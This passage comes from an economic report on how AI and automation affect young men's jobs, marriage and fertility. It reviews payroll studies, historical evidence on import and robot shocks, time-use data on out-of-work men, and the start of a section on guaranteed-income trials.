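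A robot can displace workers even if it makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a packing robot handles 200 parts an hour and fails on 4% of them. If a person needs a minute to fix each failure, he spends eight minutes an hour on each robot and could look after about seven. Whether seven robots could replace seven workers would depend on the robots' speed and cost.

The severity of mistakes probably matters as much as their frequency. A dropped part in a factory is cheap to fix, but a wiring error behind a finished wall is expensive, and a lorry that misjudges a junction can kill someone. Factories and warehouses are also more predictable than building sites, where the layout changes daily. Young men who pick, pack and move goods are therefore likely to face competition from robots before those who build and repair things.

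Driving is harder to classify. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the technology no longer depends on a breakthrough. Long motorway routes between depots look easier to automate than local deliveries, where the driver also unloads, finds the right door and deals with customers. In the task model, a young delivery driver could keep those tasks even if the van drove itself, although the firm might need fewer people.

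Official forecasts show little sign of a threat to manual jobs. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) predicts that American employment will grow by 3.1% in transportation and warehousing between 2025 and 2035, and shrink by only 0.4% in production occupations. It predicts a larger fall of 4.0%, or about 752,000 jobs, in office and administrative support. However, BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to work if progress is much faster. The projections are therefore weak evidence about the threat from robots, since rapid progress is what would put manual jobs at risk.

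### Construction work on data centres

For now, AI is creating some manual jobs, because companies need people to build and wire data centres. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, cites an estimate that the AI boom generated more than 110,000 construction jobs in 2024, and reports that construction workers on these projects often earn 25% to 30% more. The institute wants to show that AI is good for American workers, but it is plausible that the boom has added construction jobs, and spending on data centres has risen a lot since 2024.

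The United States has about 170 million jobs, so 110,000 is only roughly one in every 1,500. BLS expects AI's demand for electricity to help make utilities the fastest-growing sector over the decade, but the sector would add only 58,800 jobs. Construction crews also have to move on when a data centre is finished. The America First Policy Institute replies that companies will keep starting new ones, but that depends on continued investment.

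These jobs are also much easier for some young men to get than for others. A qualified electrician can take one immediately, but a man who has been out of work and education for two years would first need an apprenticeship or a labouring job, and may live hundreds of miles from the nearest site.

The young men most exposed now are graduates starting out in fields such as software and finance, and non-graduates in customer service, sales and clerical work. Warehouse workers, machine operators and drivers will join them if robots and driverless vehicles become cheap and reliable, and construction and repair workers will probably be the last affected. Manual workers could be affected sooner if young people who can't find office jobs apply for manual ones instead. Exposure scores would not measure this added competition.

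## Payroll records and labour surveys since 2022

Payroll records and household surveys can show whether employers have hired fewer people in jobs where exposure scores suggest AI could replace them. US employers have done so, at least for beginners in the most exposed jobs, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The Stanford-ADP study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

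Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the rest, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. The measure also counts twice some people who are still in work, though they may well be worse off. For example, a graduate who takes a warehouse job because he can't get an office job lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second.

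The study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among experienced workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more dismissals or resignations. Since 2022 both hiring and departures have slowed in most of the labour market. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, while hiring slowed more. Most of the people who lost out are therefore people who were never hired, and a programme that helps only laid-off workers would miss them.

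The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much of this use in each occupation was automation, where the AI does a task outright instead of helping a person. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point after 40. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where AI mostly helped workers.

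The study also found that base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, and that starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. The data exclude bonuses, overtime and share awards, so employers may have cut pay in ways the study can't detect. Still, the result is a problem for models like Korinek and Suh's, in which wages fall until everyone has work. So far, employers seem to be offering fewer first jobs at about the same salary.

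### Weaknesses in the evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused, and they report several problems themselves.

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was already moving differently before ChatGPT. In a second set of firms, which the researchers could follow from 2018, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain, returning exposed jobs to about their earlier position by November 2022. The other 17 points came later. If the decline were just a correction, it should have stopped in 2022, but its continuation doesn't show that AI was the cause.

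Adjusting for education changes the results more. In the firms followed since 2018, young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut this gap to 9.1 points, which was only weakly significant. In the larger set of firms followed since 2021, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

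Which estimate to believe depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, for example, the adjustment rightly removes a cause unrelated to AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The adjustment is also hard to make well because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are few similar jobs to compare.

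Graduate jobs don't fully explain the pattern, because even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. There, the gap extends to workers as old as 30, so a young man without a degree who works in a call centre or an office may be at risk for longer than a graduate.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the ADP sample, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which is easily consistent with no gap. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows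 exposed young workers doing much better than others.

Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement. Without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample. The 19% figure therefore probably overstates the gap across the whole economy, although the evidence for office-based industries is fairly strong.

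In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that their estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation, although the estimates still point in the same direction.

### The dispute over causes

Three other explanations have attracted the most attention: a shortage of vacancies, higher interest rates and remote work.

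In a St. Louis Fed analysis, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens compared young people's employment across states and months with the number of job openings and several other factors. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the rate for those aged 25 to 64 hardly changed. They found that the fall in job openings was the largest factor, but that growing demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall in young people's employment rate and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate.

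Rodgers and Kassens measured AI by counting job advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning. This shows whether employers expect more of beginners, but not whether software is doing beginners' work. If a firm stops advertising junior posts because AI can do the job, their analysis counts this as a drop in openings rather than an effect of AI. In their model, the decline of manufacturing also raises recent graduates' employment rate by 2.2 points, which is implausible as a causal effect. Their separation of AI's effects from those of the business cycle is therefore rough.

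There is better evidence for a general hiring slowdown that includes jobs AI can't do. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) notes that summer hiring of teenagers weakened sharply in 2025, although AI had not replaced workers in summer jobs such as lifeguarding. A hiring slowdown hurts beginners most because they need to find a job, while older workers can stay in the ones they have. It could also hit occupations exposed to AI harder, since many require a degree and so hire most of their new workers at 22 or later.

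Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this would explain. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for that group are volatile.

The argument about interest rates rests on timing, since the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage firms from expanding. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changed the estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Leaving out technology firms and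 computer occupations makes little difference to the results.

In a New York Fed study described by Lichtenberg, Emanuel and colleagues attribute a large share of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work. This is plausible because beginners are harder to train remotely. But adjusting for remote work reduces the Stanford estimate only from 17.9 points to 15.2, and the gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, which include exposed jobs such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement may come from the data.

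AI probably explains part of the gap. None of the three rival explanations predicts that losses would be largest where people use AI to automate tasks, or that they would fade steadily with age. The decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs is also sharpest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways. A more convincing test would compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI. The researchers can't do this with ADP's records because the firms are anonymous.

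### Young men compared with young women

Lichtenberg reports how fast employment changed each year after late 2022 for men and women aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample.

| | Young men | Young women |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −2.5% a year | −4.5% a year |
| Least exposed fifth of occupations | +2.7% a year | +1.3% a year |

Young women did worse in both rows, so something other than AI must be holding back their employment. The difference between the rows is a better guide to AI's effect, and it is similar for both sexes, at 5.2 points a year for men and 5.8 for women. Over three and a half years, these rates would leave employment in the most exposed jobs about 17% behind the least exposed for men and 19% for women.

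The Stanford and ADP researchers attribute most of the difference between the sexes to the jobs they hold, so a young man in an exposed occupation seems to face nearly the same disadvantage as a young woman in one. The researchers have not yet explained why women's employment grew more slowly in jobs with little exposure.

Men in the most exposed fifth are more concentrated than women in technical jobs, such as software development and managing information systems, which usually go to graduates. So the most affected men are not typical of young men outside work and education.

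### Young men's unemployment since 2025

The idea that AI was hurting young men in particular spread in 2025, when more young men than young women were unemployed. Fortune linked this to men looking for work in technology and finance while women moved into health care. But the Center for American Progress found that the rise in unemployment among men under 25 that year was mainly among teenagers, few of whom would have applied for jobs in software or banking.

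The difference between the sexes had reversed by the following summer. Unemployment among men aged 16 to 24 fell from 11.0% in July 2025 to 8.8% in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Unemployment Among Youth* (2026). The rate for young women showed little statistical change, going from 10.5% to 9.4%.

The monthly rates for ages 20 to 24 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) show that the comparison can easily change.

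| Month in 2026 | Men aged 20–24 | Women aged 20–24 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| July | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| August | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| September | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| October | 8.1% | 6.8% |

One could argue from the June figures that young women were in trouble, or from the October figures that young men were. Men's unemployment had already been 8.2% in April and May, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), so the October rate was not a new high. Some of the movement is probably sampling error, because these are small groups within a survey of about 60,000 households.

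Unemployment among young men can rise even when the number working doesn't fall. About 7.68 million men aged 20 to 24 had jobs in June and 7.70 million in October. Their unemployment rate rose because roughly 120,000 more were looking for work. This also explains how the Roosevelt Institute could find that men in this age group had gained jobs since January 2025, even though their unemployment was high for some of that time. Madowitz argues that men aged 35 to 64 have struggled more.

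In July 2026, 55.7% of men aged 16 to 24 were in work, little changed from a year earlier.

Male graduates are a partial exception because, as Fore reported, they have lost their advantage over other men their age. In the St. Louis Fed figures, which combine men and women, unemployment among recent graduates rose by 2.0 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, compared with 0.2 points among people entering the labour market with no more than a high school diploma. Rodgers and Kassens estimate that demand for AI skills added 1.7 points to graduates' unemployment and 0.2 points to the less-educated group's.

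Even among graduates, AI is not the only possible cause of rising unemployment. The Roosevelt Institute found that unemployment had risen most since early 2022 among people aged 25 to 34 with advanced degrees, and suggested that federal hiring freezes and delayed science grants might be part of the reason.

Hiring was weak again in November 2026, when American employers cut 6,000 jobs although economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs. The industry employs a quarter of working Americans aged 16 to 24, so young people can lose many jobs in a bad month even if AI has little to do with it.

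### France, Canada and missing white-collar jobs

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern, which makes purely American causes, such as changes in US tax law, less likely. It doesn't rule out interest rates or remote work, which also changed in France.

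Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a general slowdown. In the ADP sample, however, young people's employment in such jobs grew.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

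Unlike the 1.5 million figure, the fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on assuming that the old trend would have continued, but it seems to conflict with the growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the most exposed occupations. White-collar jobs and highly exposed jobs are not quite the same, which may explain some of the difference. Their Stanford study also follows only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout, where employment grew faster than in the country as a whole. Its finding of no widespread displacement may therefore be a little too reassuring.

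### Men who were already outside work

Payroll records leave out men without jobs, so the 19% gap can't show whether AI has made things worse for a man who left school in 2019 and has never had steady work.

Household surveys include young men who are not on a payroll. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found that the decline mostly reflects fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work mattered less. This could be bad news for men who have stopped looking for work, but people outside the workforce also include students, who probably account for most of these moves because exposed occupations often require qualifications.

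The St. Louis Fed results suggest that AI has so far had little effect on young people with less education. Among new entrants with no more than a high school diploma, the employment rate rose by 0.8 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Among Black new entrants with the same education, however, the employment rate fell by 6.3 points and the unemployment rate rose by 12.8 points. Demand for AI skills accounted for 1.4 points of that rise in unemployment, and the analysis's five factors together explain only about a third of it. These figures include women, and they measure AI only by the skills that employers advertise for.

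In October 2026, 43.5 million American men of all ages were outside the labour force, many of them retired, and about 2.7 million of them wanted a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 278,000 as discouraged, meaning they had looked for work in the past year but had stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them. The figures don't show whether AI contributed to that belief.

These men may also face more competition from graduates who can't find office jobs. Young people's employment has grown in less exposed occupations, but the Stanford study doesn't show how many of those jobs went to graduates, because it measures how many graduates an occupation usually employs, not whether each new worker has a degree.

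## What earlier losses of men's jobs did to work, marriage and births

AI has been affecting hiring for about four years at most, too short a time to show how it will affect marriage and births. Three earlier changes in American men's work offer better evidence: competition from Chinese imports, the spread of industrial robots and the fracking boom. Each is a natural experiment, because it changed men's prospects much more in some places than in others, for reasons that had little to do with the men themselves. Imports and robots made men worse off, while fracking raised their pay.

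### Why a man's earnings might affect whether he marries

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's theory that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialise in paid work and the other in the home. This gain grows with the gap between their wages. As an invented example, suppose a man earns $25 an hour, his partner earns $15, and they must give up 40 hours of paid work a week between them to look after a child. If each gives up 20 hours, they lose $800 a week. If she gives up all 40, they lose $600, so specialising is worth $200 a week. If his wage falls to $17, specialising is worth only $40. If hers falls to $7 instead, it is worth $360. Becker's theory therefore predicts that marriage will become less common when men lose good jobs and more common when women do.

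The sociologist William Julius Wilson, writing about poor Black neighbourhoods in American cities, put more weight on men's absolute earnings. When factory jobs disappear, fewer men can offer a partner a secure living, whatever women earn. Wilson's theory also predicts fewer marriages when men lose work, but it does not predict more marriages when women lose work.

### Chinese imports

*When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2014. Some had specialised in goods that China began to export in large quantities, while others faced little such competition. Imports can also rise because American firms are failing for other reasons, so the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China.

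A typical decade's rise in import competition lowered the share of people aged 18 to 39 with factory jobs by about one percentage point for both sexes. But total employment fell by 1.5 points among men and 0.9 among women, because men also lost work outside manufacturing. Men's earnings fell by more than women's at almost every level of pay, and the difference as a share of earnings was largest among the lowest paid.

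Among people aged 18 to 25, the share of men neither working nor studying rose by 0.7 percentage points relative to women. Almost all the fall in young women's employment was matched by higher enrolment in education, whereas young men who lost work mostly ended up out of both work and education.

Over a decade, import competition also added 64 male deaths per 100,000 people aged 20 to 39, beyond any change in women's deaths. Most of these extra deaths were from drugs and alcohol, HIV or homicide.

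The same rise in competition reduced the share of women aged 18 to 39 who were married by about one percentage point, and annual births by 1.5 per 1,000 women. To test Becker's prediction, Autor and colleagues divided each area's import competition by the share of men in each industry's workforce. The table shows their estimates for two equally large shocks, one to men's industrial jobs and one to women's.

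| | Shock to men's jobs | Shock to women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children living in poverty | +2.1 points | −1.1 points |

The right-hand column fits Becker's theory better than Wilson's. But Autor and colleagues point out that men's earnings fell both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so they can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

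Import competition explains much more of the fall in men's employment than of the fall in marriage. The researchers estimate that between 1990 and 2014 it reduced young men's employment rate by 3.9 percentage points, over half of the actual decline of 7.2 points. It reduced the share of young women who were married by 2.4 points, out of an actual decline of 16.7. Even if the rest of the fall in men's employment had affected marriage at the same rate, men's job losses would account for only about a quarter of the decline in marriage (7.2 × 2.4/3.9 = 4.4 points), so most of that decline must have had other causes.

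### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used a similar design to study industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or move things without an operator. Carmakers used 38% of them. The researchers measured each area's exposure using the industries it had before robots spread and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. Exposed areas had not been doing unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later losses.

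One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%. The area lost about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that disappeared because local people had less to spend. The estimated national loss is smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because it allows for benefits elsewhere, such as cheaper goods.

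*The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (American Economic Association, 2025) summarises a study by Benjamin Lerch, who found that robots cut men's employment by 3.7 points between 1993 and 2014 and women's by 1.6. Most of the difference between men and women arose outside manufacturing. Displaced White workers tended to take worse-paid service jobs, while displaced non-White workers were more likely to leave the workforce. Lerch's study is not specifically about young men, but The Century Foundation found that robots in Midwestern manufacturing considerably reduced employment among young men and women with less education.

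In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021) studied income, marriage and births among people aged 16 to 50 between 2005 and 2016. An increase of 1.9 robots per thousand workers, a typical difference between areas, reduced men's income by 5.8%. Women's income fell by 1.6%, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of people divorced rose by about a tenth, from 9.8% to 10.7%, and the share living with an unmarried partner rose by a similar proportion. Marriage fell by 1%, though this could easily be chance. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, which left the overall birth rate unchanged.

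Anelli and colleagues, unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo, found that employment rose for both sexes in areas with more robots. They suggest that higher productivity created service jobs, often with lower pay. Lerch's results, which run to 2014, make a rise in men's employment harder to believe. But if Anelli and colleagues are right, lower pay can disrupt families even when men are working. In that case, a low-paid public job might do little to improve a displaced man's chances of marrying.

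The robot and import studies found different effects on births. Total births fell when imports destroyed men's jobs, but when robots cut men's pay, births shifted from married to unmarried mothers. This may be because losing a job discourages people from having children more than a pay cut does, although the studies also cover different years and age groups.

### The fracking boom

If losing good jobs makes men less likely to marry, gaining them might make men more likely to. *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (Kearney and Wilson, 2017) tests this by studying the effects of fracking, which from the mid-2000s made it profitable to extract oil and gas from shale. The shale was there long before anyone could make money from it, so its location should have little to do with local attitudes to marriage. The study covers women aged 18 to 34 from 1997 to 2012 and leaves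 out North Dakota and Montana, because so many workers moved to the oilfields there.

For every $1,000 of new oil and gas production per resident, average earnings of men without a degree rose by 4.4% and the number of jobs relative to population by 5.2%. Annual births rose by 6.0 per 1,000 women, of which 3.6 were to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. Marriage, cohabitation and divorce showed no clear change. A separate comparison of 2000 with 2011, which allowed more time for couples to respond, showed no increase in marriage either.

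Few places had a boom that large. Even in the top tenth of producing areas, production averaged only $500 to $600 per resident a year, which implies a rise of about 2.4% in the pay of men without degrees. Not many couples would marry because of a raise that small, but it apparently increased births by about 3%.

Kearney and Wilson think the explanation may be a change in social norms. They compared fracking with the coal boom and bust in Appalachia in the 1970s and 1980s, when far fewer people had children outside marriage. The table shows their estimates of what happened when earnings per person rose by 10%.

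| | Coal, 1970s and 1980s | Fracking, 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate within marriage | Up 7.5% | Up 12.4% |
| Birth rate outside marriage | Down 25.5% | Up 12.4% |
| Women who have never married | Down 9.6% | No clear change |

During the coal boom, couples with more money seem to have married and then had children. By the 2000s, couples were more willing to have children without marrying. Births outside marriage also rose more in fracking areas where they were already common, as one would expect if social norms influenced couples' decisions.

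This evidence is only suggestive. The difference between the two kinds of fracking area could be due to chance, and the share of residents who belonged to a church made no detectable difference. Fracking also raised women's earnings, by about half as much as men's, which according to Becker's theory would weaken any effect on marriage. When Kearney and Wilson looked at fracking in the coal region alone, their estimate for marriage was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a response as large as the one in the coal boom.

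In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), Kearney concludes that improving men's economic position won't necessarily raise marriage rates. This is compatible with the import study, because the loss of men's jobs may have helped make unmarried parenthood normal, and that norm could persist after men's earnings recover. Replacing a displaced man's income or job might therefore help him have children without making him more likely to marry. Cash without a job could have different effects from fracking, which mostly gave men better-paid work.

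### Lost jobs or better leisure?

Imports and robots can explain why men lost their jobs, but not necessarily why so many have remained out of work. Some blame weak demand for their labour, while others think that benefits, family support and better entertainment have made it easier to live without a job.

The case for weak labour demand as a cause is that men's employment fell most where employers needed fewer men. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed research on the period from 1999 to 2018 and found that, apart from population ageing, the largest measurable causes of the decline were on the demand side, especially imports. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, also names robots and gives disability insurance a smaller but real role. Abraham and Kearney thought the evidence on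 leisure technology, social norms and opioids was too unclear to support a conclusion.

Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, makes the opposite case. In an essay excerpted in Hot Air's *The idle army* (2016), he observes that immigrants who dropped out of high school are as likely to be working or looking for work as American-born college graduates. If employers had no use for men with little education, these immigrants should be out of work too. He also observes that married Black men are more likely to be in the workforce than unmarried White men.

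This shows that many men with few qualifications can find jobs, but not why others don't. People who emigrate to find work are unusually motivated and more likely to move to where the jobs are. Marriage may encourage men to work, but the import study suggests that having work also helps men marry.

Eberstadt also relies on time diaries, in which men who are not in the labour force ("NILF") report little housework, caring or volunteering. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Prime-Age NILF Men Do All Day?* treats these men as a preview of how some people would live on a basic income. They are a poor guide because many are ill or disabled and others stopped looking for work after losing a job, whereas a basic income would go to everyone. The randomised trials of cash payments are a much better test.

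*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021) makes the most careful version of the leisure argument. It studies men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours have fallen by more than those of older men or women since 2004. Young men now spend more time on video games and other recreational computing, but that might be only because they have more free time. To test this, the researchers estimated how people normally divide up an extra hour of leisure. If 10% more leisure usually leads to 20% more gaming, for example, but gaming has risen by 50%, the excess suggests that games have become more attractive. A man may then want more free time than before, even if his wage is unchanged.

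By this method, better games and computers would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3.0%, or between 38% and 79% of the amount by which their hours fell more than older men's. The effect is a smaller share of the total fall in young men's hours. Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* reports that average annual hours among young men with less than a college degree fell 13%, from 1,801 in 2000 to 1,559 in 2015. The years and groups don't match exactly, but an effect of up to 3% would be less than a quarter of that drop. The 1.5% to 3.0% estimate also depends on the researchers' model of how people trade work against leisure, since it doesn't come from a randomized experiment.

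### How young NEET men spend their days

*How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) compares NEET men and women aged 16 to 24 using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did in a day. The figures are average hours per day from 2021 to 2024.

| | NEET men | NEET women |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, including television and games | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Care, housework and errands | 1.9 | 3.5 |
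| The same, plus minding a child while doing something else | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Time alone, leaving out sleep, personal care and work | 7.8 | 4.6 |

NEET men play games for about two hours a day more than NEET women, which accounts for most of the difference in leisure. NEET men also spend about two hours a day more alone than men who are working or studying. O'Rourke takes this as a sign that many young NEET men are withdrawing from social life as well as from work, while many NEET women are looking after children.

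The St. Louis Fed's *How Are “Disconnected” Young Adults Spending Their Time?* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same survey. It reports that 18- to 24-year-olds who are neither working nor studying do more caring, housework, job-hunting and informal paid work than others their age, and that the two groups have similar leisure patterns. But it doesn't separate men from women, so young mothers may account for much of the caring. It also seems to compare whether people do an activity at all, rather than how long they spend on it. Almost everyone has some leisure in a day, so that comparison would miss the difference between two hours and eight. O'Rourke's figures are therefore more informative about young men.

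Averages also hide variety. *Time use patterns among U.S. disengaged youth* sorted the diaries of 1,129 people aged 16 to 24 into five groups, including people who spent their days socialising, raising small children or volunteering. Some NEET men are sicker or more troubled than an account of gaming would suggest. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pervasive Substance Use Among Economically-Inactive Men*, written by addiction researchers, found that a disturbing proportion spend much of their time obtaining, using or recovering from drugs and alcohol.

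Time diaries can't show whether leisure keeps men out of work, because men who can't find a job also have more free time. But NEET men already had 7.0 hours of leisure a day in 2003–2006, before smartphones and most online gaming, and they have gained only 0.8 hours since, so modern games have probably changed how these men spend their free time more than how much they have.

The evidence fairly strongly favours lost demand for labour as the main reason that employment has fallen since 2000 among men without degrees. Video games and benefits were available across the country, but employment fell further in the places that competed with Chinese imports or installed more robots. The fracking boom also supports this explanation, because jobs multiplied when employers needed men without degrees. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that, over the past 30 years, men aged 25 to 54 outside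 the labour force have become slightly less likely to give illness or disability as the reason. That fits poorly with the view that disability benefits have been drawing ever more men out of work.

Lost demand for workers is a weaker explanation of what young men do after losing work. It can't explain why young women who lost work to imports went into education while young men went into neither work nor education. Games, family support, poor preparation for college or ideas about suitable work for men could contribute, but none of these studies shows how much each one matters. Leisure probably prolongs some men's time out of work more often than it causes it. If so, offering men jobs would help more than trying to make idleness less comfortable, though some would need persuading to take them.

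### What carries over to AI

Imports and robots mostly affected manual jobs, many of them held by men, whereas AI threatens office jobs that women are more likely to hold. Becker's theory and the import study both suggest that losing these office jobs would reduce marriage less than the earlier losses did, and could even increase it.

In the import estimates, a shock to men's jobs reduced marriage by 3.6 points and an equal shock to women's jobs raised it by 2.0. As a rough guide, the two effects would cancel if men suffered about 36% of the job losses. Men suffered about 60% of the losses from the import shock. The ADP payroll shares imply that, with equal numbers of young men and women in work, men would hold about 43% of the jobs most exposed to AI. If AI job losses followed that split, the import estimates imply that marriage would still fall, but by only about a quarter as much as it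 did for an import shock of the same size.

This calculation assumes that couples who work in offices behave like couples in factory towns, but they may not. Graduates more often expect both partners to have careers, so they have less to gain from specialising, and a 23-year-old who can't find an office job may only postpone marriage. Any extra marriages would also be a doubtful benefit if women married because they could no longer afford to stay single.

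Job losses from imports and robots were heavily concentrated in some towns, where shops and builders lost business as well. Office work is more spread out, so AI may do less damage to any single town, but a displaced man would also have fewer thriving places to move to. The earlier studies measure how much worse exposed areas did than others, so they can't show what would happen if most areas declined together.

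Young men whom AI keeps out of a first job most closely resemble 18- to 25-year-olds in areas that lost jobs to imports. Young women in those areas could turn to education, which led towards office and professional jobs that imports did not affect. That route may be less reliable now because AI is reducing entry-level hiring in some of those jobs. Young men who also turn to education might do better to train for health care or a skilled trade.

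If AI-controlled robots and vehicles spread through warehouses, factories and haulage, the earlier studies will become much more relevant. Young men hold most of those jobs, so their earnings would fall relative to young women's, as they did in the areas that competed with Chinese imports.

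## Randomised trials of regular cash payments

Randomised trials can show whether a monthly payment would lead more men to stop working, which time diaries can't. Researchers choose at random which volunteers receive the money, so any sizeable later difference between the groups is probably due to the payments. Nearly all these trials test a guaranteed income, not a universal basic income, and most include more women than men.

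### The OpenResearch study

The most thorough American trial comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit research group. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

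Participants' household incomes were all below three times the federal poverty line. They averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment was worth 40% of the average household's income. Only about a third of participants were men, so roughly 330 men received $1,000 a month. The trial excluded people on federal disability benefits, so its results may not apply to many of the men who say disability keeps them out of work.

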